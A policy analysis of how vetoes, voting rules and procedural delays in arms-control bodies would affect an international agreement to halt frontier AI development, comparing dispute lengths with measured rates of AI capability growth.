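The effect of a veto also depends on who states the conclusion. FAS's *Article IV*, an analysis of the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, notes that the treaty's technical staff may not state any conclusion about whether a state has complied. They report the data, and governments decide what the data mean. Under that arrangement, a veto over the finding leaves the public without an official verdict. If an AI agreement let the technical body publish a developer's score and declare that it crossed the threshold, a veto would stop the legal consequences, but the public would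 still learn of the finding.

### Who has to agree

The table compares the rules of four existing agreements with those of the draft by Scher and colleagues. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, so its council has not been formed.

| Body | To inspect | To find a breach | May the accused state vote? | Can one state block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council (15 members) | 9 votes, with no permanent member against | The same | Yes, except on peaceful settlement of a dispute | Yes, any of the five permanent members |
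| IAEA board (35) | The director general can ask; a majority of those voting can call access urgent | A majority of those voting | Yes, if it is on the board | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention council (41) | Goes ahead unless 31 vote to stop it within 12 hours | 28 votes | Not on stopping the inspection | No |
| Test-ban treaty council (51) | 30 votes within 96 hours | 34 votes | Not on the inspection | No |
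| Draft by Scher and colleagues (2 at first) | Both members | Both members | Yes, if it is on the council | Yes, either member |

Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Voting System*, contains the Security Council's veto rule. By long practice, a permanent member that abstains does not block a decision. The article also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only from decisions on settling the dispute peacefully, not from those on sanctions or force. The duty is weak even where it applies. Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* examines whether the duty should have kept Russia from voting on its own invasion of Ukraine. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution on the invasion that 11 members supported.

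The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties both bar the accuser and the accused from voting on an inspection, but abstaining has opposite effects under the two. Under the chemical convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters vote stops it, so abstaining helps the accuser. Under the test-ban treaty, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), an inspection needs 30 votes in favor from the 51 members. Not voting therefore helps the accused, and 22 members can block an inspection by voting no, abstaining or staying away.

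ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes the five nuclear powers making deals with one another on verification and on what the treaty would ban. China wanted inspections to require approval by two-thirds of the council, but settled for 30 votes in a late deal with the United States. Once inspectors are in the country, they must send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the whole council votes within 72 hours to end it. A state under review can therefore block an inspection if 22 governments withhold approval, but needs 26 to vote to end one that has already started.

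Abstentions matter just as much for findings. The IAEA board counts only votes for and against, so 17 votes, less than half the board, were enough for its 2011 finding against Syria. Under a rule requiring two-thirds of all members, like the one for the chemical weapons council, the finding would have needed 24. The findings against Iran in 2005, with 22 votes, and in 2025, with 19, would also have failed. Only the 1993 finding against North Korea, with 28, would have passed. Some governments might have voted differently if their abstention had counted against the finding, but Arden would clearly prefer the two-thirds rule, because it could then avoid a finding without winning anyone over if enough members abstained.

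Many states do prefer to abstain. A 2021 memo from the Washington think tank FDD classed 38 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention as frequent abstainers, compared with 27 that regularly voted with Russia or otherwise against American positions. In July 2020, the convention's council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind three attacks. If one supporter had abstained instead, the decision would have had exactly the 28 votes it needed.

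A smaller risk is that a state could stall by disputing what counts as procedure. Under both treaties, a simple majority can decide procedural questions, but if members disagree about whether a question is procedural, they must treat it as substantive unless the larger majority decides otherwise. Arden could argue that setting a date for the vote on its model is a substantive question, and its opponents would then need two-thirds of the council to set the date.

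### Syria, 2013–2021

The actual vetoes on record come from arms control and sanctions, and several concerned Syria. In September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, the Security Council unanimously ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons and said it would impose measures if Syria did not comply. In August 2015 it created, again unanimously, a joint UN–OPCW inquiry to identify who was responsible for continuing attacks. By October 2016 the inquiry had blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State for one with mustard agent.

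Russia first vetoed the consequences of the inquiry's findings. On February 28, 2017, nine Security Council members voted for sanctions over the attacks, Russia, China and Bolivia voted against, and three members abstained. The findings stood, but the penalties promised in 2013 did not follow.

Russia then ended the inquiry itself by blocking extensions of its mandate until it ran out. On October 24, 2017, Russia vetoed an extension that had 11 votes in favor and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. Two days later, the inquiry blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack in the town of Khan Shaykhun. On November 16 Russia vetoed another extension with the same vote count, and the next day it blocked a Japanese proposal to keep the inquiry going for just 30 days, which had 12 votes in favor.

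Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on evidence they could not trace securely. It proposed a resolution that would have continued the inquiry but required it to investigate the attack again, and only four members voted for it. The objection to the missing visit had some merit, but a state that wanted better evidence had little reason to reject 30 days to discuss how to get it.

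The inquiry needed the Council's permission to continue, so Russia could end it with one vote, without overturning a finding or persuading anyone else to close it. If a technical body's mandate expired every year, any state that could block its renewal could end it the same way.

States got around Russia's veto by going to the OPCW, where Russia had none. Under the convention's *Article VIII The Organization*, a request for a special session of all members needs support from one-third of them, and decisions on matters of substance need two-thirds of those voting. On June 27, 2018, the members voted 82 to 24, with 71 votes needed, to give the OPCW the power to identify who had carried out attacks in Syria. Two-thirds of all 193 members would have been 129, so the measure passed only because absent and abstaining governments did not count.

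The members got their new power 222 days after the old inquiry closed. Russia and others then opposed funding it, but the members approved the OPCW's budget that November by 99 to 27. Syria refused to cooperate with the new team. In its first report, published on April 8, 2020, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. That was 873 days after the inquiry closed, though hiring and investigation would have taken some of that time anyway. According to The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, the team issued a second report on April 12, 2021, blaming Syria for an attack at Saraqib in 2018. Nine days later the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions.

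FDD (2021) concluded that the two-thirds rule had let Russia delay the OPCW's work but not halt it. That is a fair description of the findings, but not of enforcement. According to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, the members can suspend a state's rights and recommend collective measures, and must inform the Security Council and the General Assembly of especially grave cases. Only the Security Council can make sanctions compulsory, and Russia has a veto there, so governments that wanted to punish Syria had to impose their own sanctions.

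### North Korea, 2024

Russia again used an expiring mandate in the case of North Korea. Since 2009, a panel of experts had reported to the Security Council on violations of the sanctions over North Korea's nuclear program. By early 2024, some suspected violations involved Russia. The United States and others said Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

On March 28, 2024, Russia vetoed a one-year renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen Security Council members voted for the renewal and China abstained. Russia said that the sanctions should have an end date and that the panel had become a tool of the West. The panel closed on April 30, when its mandate expired. The sanctions remain in force because they have no end date, and other permanent members could veto a resolution to lift them.

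On October 16, 2024, 169 days after the UN panel closed, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries announced a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. The team published its first report, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, on May 29, 2025, which was 394 days after the panel closed.

Russia cannot close the replacement team or delay its reports, and the team has no experts chosen by Russia or China, as the UN panel did. But its eleven members are the United States and its partners, so Russia and China can dismiss its reports as partisan, and governments outside the team have no UN duty to answer its questions. The OPCW's solution had more authority because the convention's members adopted it under the convention's own rules.

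Both replacements also depended on evidence people could collect from outside. Witnesses left Syria, samples reached laboratories, and satellites and customs officers could follow ships. If Arden's ally shut down the technical body, outsiders would have no comparable evidence to substitute for testing the model.

### The United States or China under review

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives vetoes to the United States and China, the two states most likely to need them. They are the first members of the Executive Council, where all proactive decisions require consensus. If they can't agree, nothing changes. Each member can also veto decisions of the technical body. The practical effect depends on the decision, as an invented example shows.

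Suppose an American lab wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 operations, half the draft's limit, which would take about 12 days on 500 H100s. Because the run is large enough to need monitoring, the United States must first give the technical body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors must then be present at the data center and both approve the run in writing. Either may refuse or require changes, and the draft doesn't limit their reasons, so the Chinese inspector alone could keep the lab from starting.

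Suppose both inspectors sign. Six days later, the technical body sees worrying abilities in the half-trained model and orders a pause. The draft lets it pause a single run or a whole class of runs. The United States vetoes the order and the training continues. The draft doesn't say how soon a veto must come, whether the pause holds in the meantime, or whether the Chinese inspector may withdraw a signature. With six days of training left, any of these omissions could determine whether the run finishes.

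China now suspects that the United States has a second, secret cluster and asks for a challenge inspection. An inspection needs consensus, so the United States can block it. China then asks the council to rule that the United States has violated the agreement. The United States can block that ruling too, and without it the council can't order additional monitoring, demand the surrender of chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. If the lab were Chinese, China would have the same veto.

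The technical body's director-general has one emergency power. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. Lowering the limit to 10^23 operations on the sixth day would make the American run illegal at once. The change lapses after 30 days unless both council members approve it. That is longer than the lab needs to finish, but the lab could save its half-trained model and resume when the old limit returned. The United States might also argue that its general veto over the technical body lets it cancel the change sooner, because the draft doesn't clearly rule this out. The draft also doesn't specify whether the director-general may reissue the same change when it lapses.

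A director-general would have to use this power knowing that either government can block a second four-year term. Either can also refuse to adopt the budget, whose regular funds all come from council members. Neither can dismiss the director-general alone, because a recall needs both.

These rules follow one principle, though they look inconsistent. When two states must agree and don't, the agreement's default stands. One state's refusal therefore keeps the chips idle when a monitored run needs approval, but protects the accused when the question is whether a violation occurred. The same consensus rule that blocks findings also prevents either government from raising the compute limit alone. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because it helps the agreement withstand short-term pressure to relax it. A party that discovers a run above the limit must likewise halt it, and may resume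 only with the technical body's approval, which the other power can veto.

The protection works best against a state that follows the rules. China alone can stop a US lab that asks for permission to train. If the lab starts a hidden run without asking, China has no request to refuse and must rely on inspections and rulings that the United States can block. The draft is therefore strict about declared training but, as written, lenient about hidden training, the kind of cheating it treats as most worrying.

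### Their reasons and their fallback

Scher and colleagues chose this structure because they think decisions about the agreement should reflect who has power over AI. The United States and China host most frontier development, and no agreement would work without them. A small council can also change the rules quickly. The technical body can act fast, subject to the vetoes, and the two governments give up as little autonomy as possible. An earlier draft relied on a more centralized international authority, whereas this one leaves most verification to the major powers.

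The United States and China each keep their own verification effort, built on their intelligence services, as a fallback for when the council can't agree. The technical body must give both countries everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. If the United States vetoed a finding, China would still have the test results. It would know at least as much as the technical body and could decide for itself whether to keep complying.

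Any party may take Protective Actions without a council vote if it has credible evidence. Outside emergencies, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China would again face each other's vetoes. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping. The council reviews the action afterward, but a ruling that an attack was unjustified would need consensus, so a council member that had launched the attack could veto the ruling.

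The war in Syria shows how quickly a blocked Security Council can lead to force. On April 7, 2018, a chemical attack killed dozens of people in the town of Douma. Russia vetoed a new inquiry on April 10, and on April 14 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and calls the choice of one target questionable. Russia couldn't have vetoed an inspection, but no state had ever used this procedure, and governments that wanted to punish Syria within days may not have wanted to wait for it. Governments may therefore leave a procedure unused even when no state can veto it.

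Unlike Syria, China could retaliate if the United States attacked one of its data centers, and the United States could do the same if China attacked. Both have nuclear weapons. Under the draft, the parties agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate, but it seems unlikely that either government would keep that promise after an attack on its own territory. Scher and colleagues call military action a last resort, but they want the threat to be explicit because they think it deters cheating and that clear limits make abuse less likely. However, the council's vetoes block the peaceful ways of settling an accusation, which makes military action more likely. Even a false alarm would be dangerous, because the accused state could veto the inspection that might have cleared it.

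### Would great powers accept less?

The best argument for a veto is that powerful states would not otherwise join. In 1945, smaller countries objected to the veto in the UN Charter, and the great powers replied that there would be no United Nations without it. The American senator Tom Connally made the point by tearing up a copy of the draft in front of the smaller countries' delegates.

A great power that can't veto a finding may leave the organization that made it, as Japan left the League of Nations. The League's rules excluded the parties to a dispute from the count, so Japan couldn't block a finding against it. On February 24, 1933, the League's Assembly voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report that rejected Japan's case for its conquest of Manchuria. Japan cast the only opposing vote and walked out. A month later it gave notice that it was leaving the League, and it kept Manchuria.

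Vetoes also protect states from wrong findings. The United States spent years accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the permitted size for nuclear tests, probably mistakenly. In a council full of American allies, it might have had the votes to turn that accusation into an official finding. China would surely worry about a majority of American allies in an AI council, and the United States would worry about a majority of Chinese allies. In a council of two, each member has a veto because any majority must be unanimous. To remove the veto, drafters would have to add members, and each power would try to fill the new seats with its allies.

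The objection to such a veto is that a state that can veto its own halt stops only when it chooses to, which it could do without a treaty. The exemption is also far larger than in earlier agreements. The Security Council's five permanent members could protect themselves and their friends, but most of the countries suspected of secretly building nuclear weapons were not permanent members. With AI, the two states that would hold the vetoes are the ones whose labs are closest to any halt threshold. Arden's government would notice that the agreement binds countries like its own most tightly and the leading states hardly at all.

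Defenders of the veto can answer that two rivals would still restrain each other. If the United States vetoed a well-founded finding, China would see the evidence and could resume its own training, which gives Washington a reason not to veto. A veto is also less burdensome than withdrawal, which has an advantage. Under the draft, a state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, whereas a state that vetoes keeps its seat, its chips and the inspectors already there. But mutual restraint works only if both governments would rather see everyone stop than race. A government that believes it can win won't be deterred by the other's threat to race.

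History also suggests that great powers don't always insist on a veto. The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives them no veto over an inspection or a finding. But chemical weapons mattered much less to them than frontier AI does now, and the United States still passed a law that lets its president refuse an inspection.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a closer parallel because it concerned weapons both superpowers valued. Neither government could vote down an inspection. Each side could carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, then 15 and later 10, but only at listed sites. The Americans had first proposed inspections almost anywhere, but dropped the idea when they considered having Soviet inspectors in their own factories and bases.

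An AI agreement could combine this with the proposal by Scher and colleagues, whose draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country but requires consensus for each one. Drafters could give the United States and China each the right to demand some of those 20 without the council's approval, at least at declared data centers. Both governments would probably have to keep a veto over sanctions and force, since no vote could compel a nuclear power to accept either. Inspections of suspected secret sites would be the hardest to negotiate, as they were in 1987.

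An AI agreement could also put mild political pressure on a vetoing state by requiring all members to debate the veto. Since April 2022, whenever a permanent member casts a veto in the Security Council, the UN General Assembly meets within ten working days to debate it. The debate after Russia's 2024 veto didn't bring the North Korea panel back. A similar rule in an AI agreement would at least let all members see the technical body's evidence, if the rule required its release.

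The most effective change would be to require signatures to continue a monitored run as well as to start it. Inspectors could approve training for one week at a time, and a run would stop unless both signed again. The United States could then still veto a finding, but its lab could not keep training without China's consent. Scher and colleagues mention hardware with a similar effect, either chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licenses or switches that let each power shut down the other's clusters. They left these out of the draft to keep its deterrents minimal. Either power could abuse this arrangement by refusing every renewal until it got a concession on trade or Taiwan. That would stop a safe medical model as well as a dangerous one, and both governments would have to decide in advance whether they could accept that.

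## How the delays compare with the speed of AI progress

A veto can block a finding permanently, but most of Arden's other methods only delay it. How much a delay helps Arden depends on how far its lab can advance before a halt takes effect. The delays compared below come mainly from arms control disputes and draft agreements, and the rates of progress from AI measurement.

### The calculation

The total delay, T, is the sum of the time spent on testing, dispute, decision and enforcement. Testing time starts when the model crosses the halt threshold, so it includes any weeks when nobody outside the lab knows the model exists. Enforcement time ends when the work stops.

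If a capability measure doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during a delay of T days. To keep models below some level L, drafters must set the halt threshold no higher than L / 2^(T/d), which is T/d doublings below L. Those doublings are the part of the safety margin that covers delay.

Suppose the members want to prevent AI from reaching a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of human work. They expect testing to take 14 days, the dispute 30, the votes 14 and the shutdown 7, for a total of 65 days. If the horizon doubles every 130 days, it grows by a factor of 1.41 over those 65 days, so the threshold can be no higher than 113 hours. If the members instead expect a delay of 684 days, as long as the IAEA board took in Iran's case, the threshold falls to 4.2 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of more than five hours in late 2025, so with that threshold the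 agreement would have had to stop frontier development a year ago.

The margin must also cover errors in the test. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, or 1.2 doublings, as much as the horizon grows in five months. Allowing for an error of that size as well as the 65 days would require a threshold of about 50 hours.

Arden's threshold is a test score, which doesn't double in this way, but the logistic curve that METR fits to its results can be used to convert one into the other. If all 100 projects were equally long and β were 1, a lab whose model scores 57 today would have one that scores 68 after 90 days, 90 after a year and 98 after 684 days. At 98, the test could hardly distinguish the model from a much stronger one.

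All of this assumes that the lab keeps working during the dispute and that growth is exponential. In its original paper, METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two.

### How fast the measures double

METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or 212 days. In January 2026, it recalculated the trend with its larger task suite.

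| Tasks | Models included | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old suite | From 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 |
| Old suite | From 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 |
| New suite | From 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 |
| New suite | From 2024 | 89 days | None given |

The two suites cover mostly the same models from 2023 on, so the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days reflects the change in tasks as much as progress in AI. The new tasks lowered the measured horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, which made the trend line steeper. METR notes that 131 days is still within the old estimate's confidence interval.

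Errors in the human times matter less here because they changed the doubling time by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's re-analysis. One untested possibility is that METR assigned stronger experts to the harder tasks. The times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the others, and the true trend could be different.

Results for individual models are too noisy to show how fast AI is progressing. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) looks back at a January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. The following month, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. Taken literally, these central estimates imply a doubling in about 65 days. But the lower limit for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, so the data could also fit very little growth.

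A longer period gives a steadier figure. According to Faisal, by November 2026 recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. An increase from 5.3 hours to 40 in roughly a year is 2.9 doublings, or one every 125 days. This is only a loose check on METR's trend, because the two figures come from different task suites and finishing some week-long tasks is not the same as a 50% success rate.

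Estimates for other skills are similar where they exist. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the doubling time for cyber tasks at 4.7 months, or about 143 days, which is within METR's interval for models since 2023.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no doubling time, because a model that scores 150 isn't assumed to be twice as capable as one that scores 75. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, and compared this with a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons from October 2024. The best score was about 127 in April 2024 and 154 in November 2025, a rise of roughly 17 points a year. At that rate, it would rise by about 4 points during a 90-day delay, slightly less than the difference between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

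Progress in ordinary work may be much slower. Naam estimates from benchmark scores that the best model on September 1, 2026 should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate from its own internal work, which was therefore about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks predict. Four months is a short period for estimating a trend, but if Naam is right, a halt threshold based on real research work would allow more time for disputes than one based on METR's tasks.

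### Sudden jumps

An average doubling time can hide abrupt changes. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. On December 1, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that both models had taken over its hardest network in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over that network.

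The institute had hardened this network and not planted any way in. The test was still easier than a real attack because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

At 4.7 months per doubling, eight months of progress would make the horizon for cyber tasks about three times as long. That seems small compared with the change from a first success on a weak network to success every time on a hardened one. Part of the explanation may be that a break-in is a chain of steps, and failing at any of them ends the attempt. Raising a model's success rate at each step from 80% to 99% would raise its chance of completing a 20-step break-in from about 1% to about 82%.

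If a halt agreement had used full control of the hardest network as its threshold, members would have had almost no warning from the scores, because one model scored zero and a later one succeeded every time. Testers could get earlier warning by counting the steps a model completes, but a safety margin based on average growth would still be too small for a jump like this.

### The delays converted into growth

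The table shows how much the time horizon would grow during the delays from the earlier sections, using METR's estimate that it doubles about every 130 days and its original estimate of seven months.

| Delay | Example | Growth at d = 130 days | Growth at d = 212 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | First clarification in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 1.03 times | 1.02 times |
| 30 days | Life of an emergency change to the limits in that draft | 1.17 | 1.10 |
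| 51 days | North Korea, from the request for access to the finding | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 70 days | Five METR evaluations in a row, at two weeks each | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 90 days | Syria's deadline in 2020 to declare its weapons | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 222 days | OPCW members' replacement for the inquiry that Russia closed | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 1 year | Notice of withdrawal in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 7 | 3.3 |
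| 684 days | Iran, from the detailed report to the finding | 38 | 9 |
| 873 days | First OPCW report to name an attacker after the inquiry closed | 105 | 17 |
| 3 years | Syria, from the inspectors' only visit to the finding (slightly less) | 340 | 36 |

Drafters could cover the first five delays with a margin of about 0.7 doublings. At 130 days per doubling, the Iranian delay would need a margin of 5.3 doublings, and the Syrian one more than eight. Margins that large would put the threshold so low that it would halt models nobody considers dangerous, and few states would agree to it. For delays of that length, the agreement has to shorten the procedure or stop the work until the procedure ends.

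The uncertainty in d also matters much more for long delays than for short ones. Across METR's interval, the formula gives growth by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 over a 90-day delay, but 19 to 84 over a 684-day delay. Over the almost seven years from Reagan's first formal charge to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's entry into force, it gives a factor of more than 600,000. That figure can't support a serious forecast, and the bottom rows shouldn't be read as predictions either.

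The long delays are also not typical. The table includes these cases because governments fought over them for years, and a dispute settled in a week leaves few records for historians to study. An agreement might have dozens of quick clarifications for every case like Iran's, and the table can't show how often such cases occur. Drafters still have to plan for them, since a state with a frontier lab and much to lose is likely to contest a finding.

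The measures become less reliable at high levels. Growth by a factor of 38 from 12 hours gives 456 hours, far above the 16-hour ceiling that METR reported in May, so nobody could check the calculation for a long dispute against a test.

Growth in task length also doesn't measure growth in danger. Gregory Lewis argues in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) that a higher score usually shows that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. A small increase in score could reflect an enormous increase in real ability, or hardly any. Lewis points out that if a model can make a scientific breakthrough even occasionally, improving its success rate adds comparatively little.

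Some evidence supports treating each doubling as a roughly equal step in difficulty at the levels where a halt threshold would now sit. Fithian found that for tasks that take humans more than 30 minutes, difficulty for AI systems rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. But difficulty does not measure danger, so a model whose horizon grows from 100 to 160 hours during a 90-day dispute may gain no dangerous ability, or it may gain the one that the agreement was written to prevent.

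### Nuclear timeliness goals

Nuclear inspectors already match the speed of their work to how quickly a violation could happen. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn different kinds of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It uses these estimates to set goals for how quickly inspectors should detect the diversion of enough material for one bomb, roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

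| Material | Time to convert it into weapon parts | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | About 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 months to a year | 1 year |

This is why inspectors should check Iran's 60%-enriched uranium every month. The one-month goal is rather lenient, because a state could convert the material in less time. The IAEA can relax some of the goals for a state once it concludes that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

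The goals apply only to the inspectors, so the board was free to take another 684 days after the director general reported on Iran in detail. Equivalent goals for AI would need to cover the dispute, the vote and the shutdown as well as the test.

It would also need an estimate of the conversion time, which for AI depends on what the lab already has. A lab with 10,000 idle H100s and a tested method could pass the compute limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues in little more than a day, too fast for any schedule of visits. A lab with a finished model that lacks only good tools and some extra training might need weeks. A lab whose best model has just crossed a threshold one doubling below the prevented level would reach that level in about 130 days on the present trend. The last two figures are reasoned guesses, and no technical body has established them, as the IAEA did conversion times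 for uranium.

A goal for the gradual case could be T ≤ m × d, where T is the length of the whole procedure, d is the doubling time, and m is the number of doublings that the margin leaves for delay. If m is one half and d is 130 days, the procedure must take no more than 65 days. The limit would rise to 106 days if d returned to 212, and fall to 44 if d fell to 89. The technical body could recalculate d every year, and the deadlines would change with it. Arden would have a reason to argue for a longer doubling time, so the agreement should fix the method and the data in advance.

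A trend based on past data may miss a change in the pace of work inside the labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that could help: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. If AI were doing a rapidly growing share of the research, the body could shorten its deadlines before the next model was scored. But the lab supplies these figures, so someone would have to check them. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations monitor its figures.

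### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposed speed limit would require developers to wait before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones, which would leave time for checks. The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei proposes this for legislation and doesn't link it to an international finding, but a halt regime could adopt it.

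The 65-day procedure from the earlier example would take slightly longer than the lower figure and much less time than the upper one. The political council might vote before Arden's lab could use its new model for research. The threshold would still need a margin, because the lab can keep working with its older models.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's commitment that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to improve future models' capabilities. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the period could lengthen over time. One METR evaluation takes about two weeks if nothing much goes wrong, so even a single re-test would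 run past the 14 days.

Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop altogether. Häggström calls it optimistic to assume that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the dangerous level, and even then the six waits would total only 84 days.

However, the delay to dangerous AI would not be a simple sum of the waits. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 60–90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For a 14-day wait, the estimates are about two and four weeks. Both sets of estimates are based on a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule applies to every incremental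 improvement and that the 60–90-day wait applies from January 2027.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence (ASI) instead, putting it at 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The delay is small because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Since both pairs of estimates come from the same project's modeling, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

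Even so, the reasoning applies to a halt. An order to stop using one model for research slows the lab only by that model's advantage over its predecessor, which is small if the lab releases models often. A pause in training alone also causes little delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. In Lifland's modeling, a delay like this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

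Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing the delay with the gap between labs, whereas Lifland was considering when the first dangerous model would appear. Six weeks can erase much of one company's lead without changing that date much. A halt of a few months could therefore be commercially disastrous for Arden even if it did little for safety, so Arden would have strong reason to fight it.

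### Would a halt dispute be faster?

AI tests take weeks if the testers have access to the model, whereas nuclear inspectors had to find buildings, take samples and trace purchases. But testing was often not the cause of the delays in the nuclear cases. In the Iranian case, the board had a detailed account of the breaches before the 684 days began, so a faster laboratory would not have shortened them. The Syrian finding took nearly three years partly because Syria kept the inspectors out, and even a two-week AI test can't start until the testers have access to the model.

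Alarm could also make governments act faster than usual. After the sarin attack near Damascus on August 21, 2013, the Security Council took only 37 days to order Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Russia supported the order, which followed pictures of hundreds of dead civilians and an American threat to bomb Syria. A score of 57 on a set of research projects would be far less frightening, at least until a model did visible harm. A regime that needed a disaster to meet its deadlines would act too late. Alarm can also lead to bad decisions, as it did over Iraq in 2003.

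Slower AI progress would help more reliably. Early in 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. On this view, the acceleration since 2024 came from labs scaling up reinforcement learning from a small share of their computing power, which they can't keep doing once it takes up a sizable share. One commenter on the essay noted that horizons at an 80% success rate had already returned to their earlier slope after o3. But even with seven-month doublings, the slow procedures would still be too slow, because horizons would grow ninefold during a delay as long as the Iranian one.

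The evidence since then suggests the opposite, especially METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. Mowshowitz adds that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though the redactions make this hard to check.

Gradual acceleration would mainly affect the long delays. If the next doubling takes 130 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, a 90-day delay still allows growth by a factor of about 1.6, but the 684-day delay allows growth by a factor of about 136 instead of 38.

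Short delays also matter more if the pace has already doubled. Time horizons doubled about every 89 days across the models released since 2024, a period close to METR's baseline for Anthropic. At twice that speed, they would double about every 45 days. This assumes that time horizons speed up as much as Anthropic's capability index did, which nobody has measured directly. If the assumption is right, the 65-day procedure needs a margin of nearly one and a half doublings, and the threshold for preventing a 160-hour horizon falls from 113 hours to about 58.

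## Whether work stops while the dispute runs

Those margins assume that Arden's lab keeps training while diplomats argue. An agreement could instead require the disputed work to stop until there is a ruling. The interim rule sets whether work continues or stops during the dispute, and it also determines which governments want a late ruling. No AI treaty has tested such a rule, so the incentives described here come from reasoning with invented figures. The evidence on how governments treat decisions that take effect by default comes from trade disputes and UN sanctions.

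### Who gains from delay

Let g be what another month of work is worth to Arden, and c what another month of disputing costs it in legal work, diplomatic favors and lost trust. If work continues, Arden gains from stalling as long as

g > c.

The inequality is the same whether or not Arden's model crossed the halt threshold. If g is $2 billion and c is $200 million, the other members would have to make disputing ten times as expensive before Arden had a reason to settle. Because g probably rises as models improve, a penalty that was high enough in the first month may be too low by the sixth.

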